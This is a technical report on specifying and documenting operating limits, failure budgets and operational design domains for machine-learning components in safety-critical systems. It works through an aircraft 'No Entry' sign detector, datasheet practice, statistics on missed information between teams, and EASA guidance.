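# Documenting operating limits and worst-case bounds for safety-critical machine-learning components

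## What an operating limit is and who depends on it

An operating limit is a stated boundary on a component's inputs, surroundings, hardware or outputs, within which the component behaves as claimed. A pump has a maximum pressure, for example, and a microchip has a range of supply voltages. Machine-learning components need limits too, but theirs are harder to find because training fits their rules to examples, so nobody can read the limits off the code. In a safety-critical system, where a failure can injure or kill people, someone still has to find those limits, document them and give them to the people who will rely on them. Those people often work in another department or company.

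### A sign detector and its three teams

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. The system is a backup, and the pilot's own lookout remains the main safeguard. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft captures images, which are pre-processed before a neural network classifies each one as containing the sign or not. Simple confirmation logic then combines twelve of these classifications and confirms a sign if at least six are detections. When a sign is confirmed, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit.

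Suppose three teams share this work. A hardware team supplies the camera and the computer, a model team trains and tests the network, and a systems team combines these parts and is responsible for the safety of the whole system.

The model team needs to know the camera's resolution, its frame rate and how it copes with glare. It also needs the systems team to specify which airports and weather the aircraft will encounter and how many missed signs are too many. The hardware team needs to know how much memory and computation the network uses per image and how quickly an answer must arrive. The systems team needs an error rate from the model team, with the conditions under which it holds, and the longest time an answer can take from the hardware team.

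Even the number twelve depends on several teams. Pai explains that it follows from how often the network produces an answer and how much time there is to detect the sign. The available time depends on the top taxiing speed (30 knots), the strongest braking (6 m/s²), the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds) and the distance from which detection has to work (85 metres). If the hardware team swaps in a slower computer, the network may no longer produce twelve answers in time, even though the model team has changed nothing.

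### What a datasheet keeps apart

Electronics engineers have long had to communicate operating limits to people they don't know, and they do it with datasheets. *Understanding and Interpreting Standard-Logic Data Sheets* (Nolan, Soltero and Rao, 2002) explains how Texas Instruments lays out the datasheets for its logic chips.

Absolute maximum ratings come first, and are the stress levels beyond which the chip may suffer permanent damage. The chip is not guaranteed to work at those levels, and long exposure to them may make it less reliable. Recommended operating conditions are narrower, and the customer's circuit has to provide them. For one logic chip in the guide, they include a supply of 2.7 to 3.6 volts and an air temperature of −40 to 85 °C. Texas Instruments uses the edges of these ranges as test conditions for the performance figures that follow.

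Those figures come in minimum, typical and maximum columns. For the delay between a clock signal and the output on the same chip, the typical value is 2.8 nanoseconds, at exactly 3.3 volts and 25 °C. The maximum is 4.2 nanoseconds when the supply stays within 0.3 volts of 3.3, and 4.7 when it drops to 2.7 volts. An engineer who designs around 2.8 nanoseconds has allowed only for the typical conditions of 3.3 volts and 25 °C.

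Analog Devices' *Typically Testing “Typical” in a Typical Manner* explains that nobody can test a typical value directly because it is a statistic. For one family of amplifiers, Texas Instruments (2020) gives a typical input offset (a small voltage error) of 125 microvolts and expects 68.2% of devices to fall within it, which leaves nearly one in three outside. The company removes from production any unit beyond the 25 °C maximum of 895 microvolts. Where a datasheet gives no minimum or maximum for a property, Texas Instruments (2024) advises designers to choose their own multiple of the standard deviation as a margin.

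A model team that reports "the network detects 90% of signs" has supplied a typical value, an average over one set of test images with a particular mix of light and weather. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training usually minimises the average error, so it gives up performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. If the rare cases become common after deployment, the error rate rises. This happens with medical imaging systems when developers train them at a university hospital and then install them in a hospital with very different patients.

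An average detection rate can hide poor performance in some conditions. In an illustrative test set of 1,000 sign images, 900 are taken in good light and 100 facing a low sun. The network finds 864 signs in the first group and 36 in the second, so its overall detection rate is 90%, the rate Pai requires in test. But when a crew taxis into a low sun, the network finds only 36% of signs. That is about four detections in twelve images, and the confirmation logic needs six.

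The comparison with chips is imperfect. Chips differ from unit to unit, and a factory can discard the bad ones. Copies of a trained network are identical, so the variation comes from the scenes in front of the camera, and nobody can screen out conditions such as a sunset. Pai adds that a network that no longer learns is deterministic, so if it misses the sign in a given image once, it will miss it every time. Networks also have no good counterpart to a chip's absolute maximum rating. An image that is far too dark does not damage a network, which still returns an answer, and that answer may look like any other.

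### Assumptions, guarantees and the standing of a number

A datasheet is in effect an agreement between a component's maker and its customer. The recommended operating conditions are assumptions, which the maker relies on others to ensure. The minimum and maximum values are guarantees, which the maker promises as long as the assumptions hold. Researchers working on pedestrian detection for cars have written down the same pairing for learned components as an "assume-guarantee contract", which Pai cites as related work.

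His own example rests on four assumptions:

- The camera works normally, is calibrated and firmly mounted, and captures the scene faithfully.
- The scene contains nothing that the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign.
- Data travel from the camera to the cockpit warning without corruption and in the right order.
- Pre-processing adds nothing unwanted to the images.

The model team controls none of these, except perhaps the last. The second is a claim about airports, which no team in the project controls. If a mechanic remounts the camera a few degrees off, the guarantee no longer holds, and there may be no outward sign of this.

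The operating limits of a learned component are easy to leave unwritten. In traditional design, every component has a written functional specification. The National Academies report describes a learned component's specification as its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. If all the training images came from dry taxiways in daytime, then dry pavement and daylight are assumptions, even if nobody wrote them down.

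Guarantees also differ in what supports them. A limit record, the document or data file that tells other teams a component's limits, can contain numbers with four different kinds of support.

A proven number is backed by a mathematical argument that nothing can exceed it under stated assumptions. For example, if the sign detector gives twelve answers and misses the sign in at most six, it must detect the sign in at least six, so correctly built confirmation logic will confirm the sign. An enforced number is a limit that simple, separately verified logic keeps the output from passing. For example, a few lines of code could discard any answer that arrives more than 100 milliseconds (an illustrative figure) after its image, so late answers could never reach the confirmation logic, however slow the computer. A measured number comes from tests, such as the share of signs that the network missed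 in a test set. An assumed number is one that the team takes as given.

The 30-knot taxiing speed is of the assumed kind unless something on the aircraft holds the crew to it. A lot hangs on it. At 30 knots the pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 of the 85 metres. At 40 knots they would take about 97, so the aircraft would pass the sign even if the network detected it at once. (Both totals are the author's own arithmetic from Pai's figures.)

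When one team passes a number to another, the distinction between a guaranteed limit and an observed value tends to get lost. A hardware engineer might run 10,000 images through the computer, see that the slowest took 38 milliseconds, and write "max 38 ms" in the record (again illustrative). A systems engineer used to datasheets will read "max" as a guarantee, though it was only the largest value observed. Texas Instruments partly prevents this confusion with footnotes. In the sample tables that Nolan and colleagues reproduce, a note marks certain values that the company does not test in production on some military-grade parts.

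### What teams fail to pass on

The most detailed count of such failures comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a US federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019) describes how a data scientist builds the model, a software engineer integrates it, and operations staff run it. Each makes assumptions about parts that the others own. Those parts change at different rates, so two parts that fit at first can stop fitting without anyone making an obvious mistake.

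For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020 to find real cases of mismatch, meaning problems that arose because someone made an incorrect assumption about a part of the system. Two researchers independently judged whether each reported case was a mismatch, and a third settled disagreements. The team found 140 mismatches, which it traced to 232 pieces of information that nobody had communicated.

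The trained model accounted for 36% and the operational environment, the computing environment in which the model runs, for another 16%. The rest concerned the model's task and purpose (15%), raw data (10%), the development environment (9%), operational data (8%) and training data (6%). The paper presents these as shares of mismatches, but its case counts fit only if they are shares of the 232 pieces of information. Within the two largest groups, this is what was missing:

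| Subject | Missing information | Share within subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Test cases and test data | 17% |
| Trained model | Specifications and programming interfaces | 17% |
| Trained model | Decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints | 14% |
| Trained model | How to interpret the output | 14% |
| Trained model | Programming language, framework, tools and libraries | 12% |
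| Trained model | Evaluation metrics and results | 11% |
| Trained model | Version | 8% |
| Trained model | System configuration needed to run it | 5% |
| Trained model | Data buffering or time windows | 2% |
| Operational environment | Runtime metrics, logs and user feedback | 54% |
| Operational environment | Available computing resources | 32% |
| Operational environment | Required time to produce a result | 14% |

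Only one row mentions limitations by name, but several others also describe operating limits, most plainly computing resources and response time. Test data belong here too. Some software engineers did receive test data but found them of little use for integration. The data required exact outputs where an acceptable range would have made sense, and they included no faulty inputs and none from outside the training conditions, so the engineers could not use them to test the component's limits.

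These percentages cover only cases that sharing information would have prevented, and they leave out problems such as a plain shortage of training data. The study therefore describes what goes missing when communication fails, but it can't show how many failures in learned systems come from poor communication. The interviewees were all existing contacts of the researchers. Their roles also don't fully match those involved with the sign detector, because nobody in the study represented the people who design the camera or the computer.

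A follow-up survey asked practitioners how important it was to share each kind of information. For the trained model, data scientists ranked evaluation metrics first, and all 16 rated them important or very important. Three kinds tied for first among software engineers: test cases and data, decisions and constraints, and the interpretation of outputs. All 10 engineers rated each of these important or very important, and eight rated evaluation metrics that way. This fits the idea that a model team will hand over its accuracy figure while the systems team is waiting for the conditions under which that figure holds.

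The survey is thin evidence, though. It had 31 responses, 15 of them from people who had already been interviewed, so it was hardly an independent check. Almost everyone rated almost everything as important, and the difference between 10 engineers and 8 is small. Only five respondents worked in operations or management. Lewis and colleagues suspect this is why runtime metrics drew the most "not important" votes of any item in their group, even though the interviews had produced 20 examples of problems caused by missing metrics.

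Newer work is mostly consistent with this. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) lists complaints from model developers that they lack requirements, system context and representative test data, and from the integrators who receive their models that they lack test data, documentation and knowledge of how to test a model. This paper comes from the same institute, so it adds detail more than confirmation. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, 2025), based on interviews with 22 machine-learning practitioners, is a more independent check. The practitioners constructed their assumptions independently and recorded them only vaguely, which would explain much of what the institute found.

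The hardware side is still the least studied. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) attempts to fill this gap with an interview study of machine-learning teams at one hardware-centric semiconductor company.

In the newer user survey *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), 19 participants named model versioning as a challenge, more than the 13 or 14 who named each kind of missing documentation. By contrast, versions had come near the bottom of the institute's list. The participants also found "model uncertainty" and "out-of-distribution data" (inputs unlike those in training) among the harder terms to understand, which is awkward because a model team would use those terms to describe where its network stops working.

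## Deriving the model's target from the system's safety target

Pai requires the sign detector to find 90% of signs in test. That figure comes from a calculation that starts with what could happen to an aircraft if the alert fails. The systems team has to do this calculation because the model team can only test a rate it can measure. Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, point to guidance in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for a link between a model's performance metrics and the safety assessment. According to Pai, the guidance doesn't explain how to derive the model's target from the system's target, so he proposes a method.

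### From a hazard to a failure budget

The alert is meant to stop an aircraft from entering a taxiway against the permitted direction or straying onto a road that crosses its path. In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) rated failure of the alert as "minor", meaning a slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort for passengers or slightly more work for the crew. Pai summarises and partly corrects their assessment. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, and sets lower limits for failures with more severe effects.

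The "minor" rating depends on pilots continuing to look out for signs themselves. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) tells teams to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, whenever they count on a human to back up a model. If crews start waiting for the alert, they keep a worse lookout themselves, and the rating may no longer be right. The rating also covers only the alert. The same system can brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai excludes that function and notes that the exclusion affects the safety assessment.

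The systems team then uses a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the failures that could cause it, to divide the allowed probability among the parts of the system. The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert. Its possible causes include a faulty cockpit warning, a random hardware failure and a wrong output from the sign detection component, which consists of the network with its pre-processing and confirmation logic. The allowed probability of failing to confirm a sign is 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this because he assumes an average flight lasts four hours and passes two "No Entry" signs. The safety target for the component is therefore 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

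Pai gives the unit as "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, and the two differ by a factor of two if a flight passes two signs. The halving makes the most sense if the target applies to one approach to one sign.

Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A network can miss a sign while the camera, computer and cockpit display all work normally. A self-test that only checks for broken equipment would not detect this failure.

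Some aviation engineers would object to putting a network in this tree. They normally give failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they set how rigorously developers must look for and correct errors. A trained network may seem especially unsuited to a failure probability because it always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai replies that the randomness comes from the images. The network's failure probability is the probability that the camera, in service, produces an image the network gets wrong.

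Pai treats this probability as constant only while the mix of inputs stays stable, so adding an airport where crews often taxi into a low sun could raise it.

### From the budget to a single image

The component fails to confirm a sign when the network misses it in seven or more of twelve images. To calculate how often this happens, Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability, *p*, and that the misses are independent, like coin tosses. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

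P(failure) = the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images are misses. For seven misses, there are 792 ways. If *p* is 0.1, each of them has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 in 100 million, and together they come to about 4.7 in 100,000. Eight or more misses add little, so the total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. (These figures are the author's own arithmetic from Pai's formula.)

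Pai finds that the component just meets its target when *p* is 0.124. He therefore sets 0.124 as the highest acceptable true miss rate and requires a measured rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which leaves a margin for measurement error. This margin is smaller than it looks, because failure becomes four times as likely when *p* rises by only about a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.124.

The confirmation rule affects the result as much as the network does. If the rule requires fewer detections, the network can miss the sign in more images, but the component will also raise more false alarms. The table shows this for three rules. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none, with errors again independent between images. All figures except Pai's 0.124 were calculated for this report.

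| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss probability per image that meets the target | Probability of a false confirmation in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 5 in 10 million |

Pai reads the allowable miss probabilities for these three rules from a graph and gets a range of about 0.087 to 0.177. Both ends are slightly too high. With confirmation at five detections and a miss probability of 0.177, the formula gives a failure probability of 2.4 in 10,000, which is over the target. A team that uses this method should solve the formula rather than read values off the graph.

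The 2024 design by Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections to confirm a sign and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image. Under Pai's formula, its failure probability is about 4 in 10,000 (author's own calculation), twice his target. That is roughly Pai's budget before he halved it, though this may be a coincidence. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, which is often a good approximation for counts of rare events, but acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. Pai considers their justification weak. The two designs' miss rates, 0.19 and 0.1, come from different confirmation rules and different calculations, so a model team can't compare them directly.

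Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per sequence of twelve images, calculated by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by twelve. This allows at most two misses per sequence. But a network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images in about 11% of sequences, even if the misses were independent (this report's calculation). A tester who applied the ratio to every sequence would therefore reject a network that met Pai's other requirements. The ratio makes more sense as a warning level, and the limit record should label it as one.

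### When images fail together

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the network's answers are independent, which is false. Twelve successive images show the same sign, in the same light, from slightly different distances. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the answers are therefore not independent.

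Suppose the images are so alike that the network either detects the sign in all twelve or misses it in all twelve. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, so it passes the test. But because the twelve images now give no more protection than one, the component fails on one approach in ten, 500 times the target.

Even this isn't the worst case. Seven misses are enough for a failure, so misses do the most damage when they come in groups of exactly seven. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per sequence, and if all of them fell in groups of seven, about 17% of approaches would fail. No pattern of misses can do worse at that average. So, with no assumption about correlation, a miss rate of 0.1 guarantees only that the component will confirm at least 83% of signs. To guarantee the target on the same terms, the network could miss no more than about 1 image in 8,600. (All the figures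 in this paragraph and the one before it are the author's own arithmetic.)

These are extremes, but the illustrative test set from the previous section comes close to them. There, the network found 96% of signs in good light and 36% facing a low sun, for an overall rate of 90%. Suppose that each approach takes place entirely in one kind of light, that one approach in ten faces a low sun, and that misses are independent within each approach. In good light, the component almost never fails. In low sun, it fails about 76% of the time. Overall it fails on about 7.6% of approaches, roughly 380 times the target. To bring that down to 2 in 10,000 with the same network, crews could face a low sun on only about one approach in 3,800. (These figures are also illustrative, and the author's own arithmetic.)

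Nobody has published this kind of breakdown for Pai's detector, but there is evidence of the same problem on roads. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) studied trackers, programs that combine successive detections to follow nearby vehicles. Trackers usually assume that detection errors are independent over time, but Motro and Ghosh argue that detections close together in time are highly correlated, because whether a detector finds an object depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

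In one of Motro and Ghosh's examples, a laser-based detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light. Suppose the tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car's existence, and the detector misses a visible car 5% of the time. If the misses were independent, three in a row should lower that probability to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead gave each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to last between time steps. With that change, the probability fell only to 87.5%. They made similar changes for false detections, and tracking improved with all three detectors they tested. Their work concerns cars and doesn't show how strongly misses cluster on taxiways, but it gives good reason not to assume independence there.

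*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives another driving example, which defines the danger directly as a run of misses. As a car approaches a stopped car, its tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector missed 10% of images independently, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 0.1^14, or 1 in 100 trillion (the author's own arithmetic, using Pai's miss rate as an illustration). That figure is not credible for a camera in traffic, because a single patch of fog could cause all fourteen misses.

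### Whether Pai's defence works

Pai anticipates the objection. He says he uses the binomial model only to specify requirements, and that nobody may use it to verify that a network meets them. Verification has to use realistic, correlated images. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. He concludes that any network that meets the requirements in testing will also meet the safety target.

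The first part of this defence is sound. A model team can't measure a miss rate of 0.08, put it into the formula and claim that the component fails fewer than 2 times in 10,000. Pai's list of requirements also includes the component target, so a team that verified the whole list with realistic data would discover the problem.

The second part doesn't hold for the requirement on single images. A network that misses the sign in every image on one approach in ten meets that requirement exactly and fails the component target by a factor of 500. At the same miss rate, almost any tendency of misses to cluster makes failure more likely, so assuming that misses are random is not cautious. The figure of 0.1 is still useful for rejecting networks, because one that misses far more than 10% of images is unlikely to meet the component target, whatever the pattern of misses. But a miss rate of 0.1 or lower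 doesn't show that a network is good enough.

The systems team therefore has to ask for a second test that counts approaches instead of images. The model team would play back complete sequences from real or simulated taxiing, run the confirmation logic on each, and record how many signs the component failed to confirm. The sequences must have the same mix of airports, light and weather as the aircraft will encounter, and showing a rate as low as 2 in 10,000 takes thousands of them. This is expensive, so a team may be tempted to rely on the figure for single images.

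The systems team could also change the design so that fewer misses coincide. Dmitriev, Schumann and Bostanov (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, used two different neural networks to meet a more demanding level of development rigour for an airport sign classifier. This helps most when the networks fail on different images. If both depended on the same camera, low sun could make both fail at once, so a team would have to test how often they fail together before multiplying their miss rates.

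### Where this step sits in a safety case

AMLAS makes this derivation part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Researchers at the University of York developed the method, which has six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) that each contribute to the safety case.

In the first stage, the team states what the component must achieve without mentioning machine learning. For the sign detector, this is the target of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. In the second stage, the team translates the target into requirements that a model team can test, such as the miss rate of 0.1. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, say that the team must also demonstrate that these requirements are equivalent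 to the target. Pai's two figures are equivalent only if misses are independent, so in AMLAS terms the second stage is not complete until the sequence test accompanies the miss rate.

Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to check such a translation. Domain experts can review it, or the team can simulate a system that obeys the proposed requirements. For the sign detector, the team could write a simple simulation in which an artificial detector misses exactly 10% of images, with the misses grouped on a few approaches, and count the failed confirmations. The team would then find the problem before training a network.

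AMLAS takes the first stage's target as given in its argument for the component. It leaves the evidence that the systems team allocated the safety requirements correctly to the safety case for the whole system. Proving that the network meets 0.1 therefore doesn't support the "minor" rating or the estimate of two signs per flight.

### What has to travel with the number

If the systems team sends the model team only "miss rate at most 0.1", the model team cannot tell when that figure stops being the right one. The limit record also needs the component target, with its unit, and the number of signs per flight on which it is based. Assuming independence and a network miss rate of 0.1, a flight could include up to seven signs and stay within the original budget of 4 in 10,000, but an eighth would slightly exceed it (author's calculation).

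The record also needs to state that the sequence contains twelve answers and that confirmation requires six detections, in any order. If a slower frame rate left only ten answers and the rule still required six detections, the failure probability at a miss rate of 0.1 would rise to about 1.6 in 1,000, eight times the target (again the author's arithmetic). If a programmer changed the rule to require six consecutive detections, confirmation would also become harder, and the formula would no longer apply.

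Pai's four simplifying assumptions, about the camera, confusable objects, data transmission and pre-processing, must also be documented. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to include such assumptions in the description of the environment or turn them into further safety requirements. For the sign detector, the hardware team and the airline's mechanics could be required to ensure that the camera is calibrated and firmly mounted, and the systems team could be required to ensure that the data is uncorrupted. Somebody would also have to check for objects that look like a "No Entry" sign at the airports the aircraft will use.

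The record should also list what the calculation leaves out. Pai leaves robustness, the network's ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal images, for later. He suggests that robustness failures should eventually share the 0.124 with ordinary misses, leaving less for each. AMLAS, by contrast, always calls for both performance and robustness requirements.

False alarms are the other large omission. Pai considers only approaches where a sign is present, and he admits that this makes his requirements too optimistic. His fault tree treats false confirmations and missed signs as two forms of the same malfunction, but he gives the whole budget to missed signs. If the two shared it equally, the highest acceptable miss probability would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111 (author's calculation). A network that reported a sign in every image would also meet a requirement on misses alone. Hawkins and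 colleagues warn against relying on a single performance measure for this reason. A model team that receives the 0.1 limit on misses should ask the systems team for a limit on false detections before it starts training.

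## Stating the conditions under which a limit holds

Suppose the model team tells the systems team that "the network detects at least 90% of signs in normal daylight and good visibility." This sentence states conditions, but the systems team can't check them. A crew taxiing towards the rising sun is in daylight, yet the network detected only 36% of signs in that condition in the illustrative test set from the first section. Engineers might also disagree about whether 800 metres of visibility is good. The sentence also omits the mix of conditions on which the 90% figure is based.

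A condition is usable if two engineers from different teams could read the same aircraft log and agree on whether the condition held.

### The aircraft's conditions and the network's

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for operating conditions at two levels in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system is designed to work, and the operational design domain (ODD) is the equivalent set for the component that contains the learned model. Aircraft engineers already write down operating conditions, but EASA considers this practice too informal for AI-based systems and not detailed enough to guide the collection of training data.

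For the sign detector, the operational domain includes wet taxiways because the aircraft has to stop on them. The network doesn't need information about braking grip, but it depends on conditions a pilot would never list. EASA's examples include the brightness and contrast of a camera and the blur from its vibration. The team should trace each parameter in the network's operational design domain (ODD) back to the operational domain wherever a matching parameter exists there.

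The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, which lets a team restrict a component to conditions where it performs well enough. It is occasionally wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model.

Narrowing the ODD is also an easy way to make a network look better without changing it. If the model team excludes low sun, the illustrative detection rate rises from 90% to 96%. Aircraft still taxi into a low sun on one approach in ten, but the model team no longer guarantees a detection rate for them. EASA expects developers to report requirements that emerge during learning back to the system level, including the safety assessment. The systems team can then decide whether it can accept an alert that is unavailable on 10% of approaches, and how the crew will know when it is unavailable.

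The term "ODD" can cause confusion because the car industry usually uses it for the whole vehicle's operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational domain. A supplier from that industry could therefore deliver an "ODD" that contains nothing about the camera image.

### Where the European rules stand

The 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA says it is not yet definitive guidance. Formal rulemaking followed on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal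 would follow in 2026.

A proposed third issue of the concept paper came out on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. It adds systems that operate with a person present only remotely or with nobody present. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and didn't list a second proposal among its recent work. A team building the sign detector therefore has detailed guidance but no final rule, and its limit record should name the issue of the guidance it followed.

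### What each condition needs

A condition starts with a parameter, a unit and a range. Engineers tend to leave out the unit because it seems obvious. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, compare their ODD for a collision-avoidance system with one from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. They point out that the MLEAP version has no units. It gives aircraft speeds of up to 1,200, which Werner and colleagues take to be feet per minute. That is about 12 knots, far too slow for an aeroplane to fly. Feet per second would make it about 711 knots, which is much more plausible. (Both conversions are the author's own arithmetic.)

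Some conditions, such as weather in camera images, are hard to put into numbers. EASA accepts descriptions of these in words, but wants experts in both system integration and model development to review them. To describe a sign partly covered by snow, for example, the experts could agree on a set of reference photographs.

The description also has to make clear how to interpret conditions it doesn't list. Werner and colleagues mark each condition as included or excluded and assume that unlisted conditions have no effect on the system, but they say developers must validate this assumption. If the sign detector's table doesn't mention snow, a systems engineer could conclude that snow is harmless even though the model team has never tested it.

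The acceptable range for one condition can depend on another. A network might cope with dim light and with fast taxiing but fail when the two coincide, so the model team has to state which combinations it excludes. The format that Werner and colleagues use can't express such exclusions, as they acknowledge, because it treats every combination of included values as included.

Finally, the teams need to know whether anyone can observe the condition during operation. Werner and colleagues add a column for the sensor or other source that supplies each value. Some parameters have no such source, but they still belong in the ODD and in the training data. A runtime detector can't monitor them, so a mechanic, an airport or someone else has to keep them within range.

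### Why ranges are not enough

EASA defines an ODD by the distribution of its parameters as well as their ranges. In the illustrative test set, where one image in ten faces a low sun, the network finds 90% of the signs. A second set split evenly between good light and low sun would cover the same range of sun positions, but the network would find only 66% of the signs (the author's own arithmetic). Both figures are correct, and the one the systems team needs depends on how often crews face a low sun.

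Listing how often each value occurs doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two sets of 1,000 images each contain 100 with low sun and 100 with wet pavement. In one set, no image has both. In the other, the same 100 images have both, and the wet pavement reflects the sun into the camera. The two sets have the same ranges and the same frequencies for each parameter, but only one of them tests the network against this glare. (These sets are illustrative.)

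EASA distinguishes between completeness, which is whether a data set covers the whole ODD, and representativeness, which is whether the data occur in the right proportions. To check completeness, a team can divide each parameter into bands and count the examples in every combination of bands. With eight parameters and four bands each, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations (author's calculation). Few teams could fill them all, so experts have to decide which ones are impossible or unimportant.

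For representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-square test. This takes the difference between the observed and expected number in each group, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds up the results. Suppose the team expects low sun on 10% of approaches and has recorded 100 approaches, 13 of them in low sun:

(13 − 10)² / 10 + (87 − 90)² / 90 = 1.0

This is well below 3.84, the usual threshold for two groups at the 5% significance level, so the difference could easily be chance. But if the team counts the twelve images from each approach separately, it has 156 low-sun images where it expected 120, and the result is 12.0. The team would then wrongly reject the data set. The test assumes independent observations, which images from the same approach are not. (The example is illustrative and the arithmetic the author's own.)

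These tests work only for parameters that someone has thought to measure. EASA warns that simple parameters such as brightness may be too shallow to describe images, because nobody can list every possible background.

### Conditions that people would not think of

Ryan and McDermid of the University of York make a similar point in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper. They argue that engineers describe operating conditions as people experience them, while a network receives arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are difficult for people, but they may not be what makes a network fail. Relying too much on the human description would then create false confidence, and more tests based on it would fill only a few of the gaps. They give the example of a piece of street art that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus, an error that no weather category would have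 predicted.

Pai's assumption about confusable objects has the same weakness. An airport inspector can look for objects that a person might mistake for the sign, but cannot tell by looking which objects the network will mistake for it.

Ryan and McDermid suggest starting with the human description and then examining the trained network to find the conditions under which it actually works. Engineers would use the gaps between the two to improve the safety analysis and runtime checks, and would retrain only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid admit they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal patterns into terms a safety engineer could use, and might have to do it again after each retraining.

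*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the question of how to state these conditions. While the car industry builds operational design domains (ODDs) from driving scenarios, this paper starts from the data a component may receive in operation. It sorts that data into categories that help engineers set requirements and judge the effects on the rest of the system.

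Werner and colleagues describe how to derive the component's conditions from the system's. Developers select the conditions in the operational domain that matter for the component's task and express them in terms of the input the component receives. They then add the characteristics of the sensors and check expert knowledge, standards and existing data sets for missing parameters.

In one collision-avoidance example, the operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's advice covers the next 60 seconds, so the two can close a gap of at most 10,000 feet. The network's operational design domain (ODD) therefore covers altitude differences from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

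The same conversion for the sign detector would turn distance into pixels. Suppose the sign is 0.6 metres wide and the camera has a 60° field of view across 1,920 pixels. At 85 metres, the sign is about 12 pixels wide. If the hardware team switches to a camera with 1,280 pixels across the same view, the sign shrinks to about 8 pixels, and the network may be outside its ODD although nothing at the airport has changed. (The camera and sign are illustrative, and the arithmetic is the author's own.)

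The German procedure makes assumptions easy to find and challenge. For example, the collision-avoidance tables list a pilot reaction time of 0 seconds and a GPS error of zero. Werner and colleagues took the reaction time from earlier research, but a systems engineer who sees it in the table can ask for a more realistic value, such as the 3 seconds Pai allows.

The distribution column is much less useful. Werner and colleagues leave it blank except for values that never change, explaining that the distributions depend on data not yet collected. If a team fills in the column from its own data set, the data will match the ODD by definition, so the expected frequencies have to come from another source, such as flight records or weather statistics.

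Neither approach fully answers the York objection, because people still choose the parameters. Werner and colleagues concede that developers don't know which patterns in the data matter most to a network. Their example is also easy, since its network uses a few quantities that engineers understand, such as altitude difference and climb rate, which are much easier to describe than a camera image.

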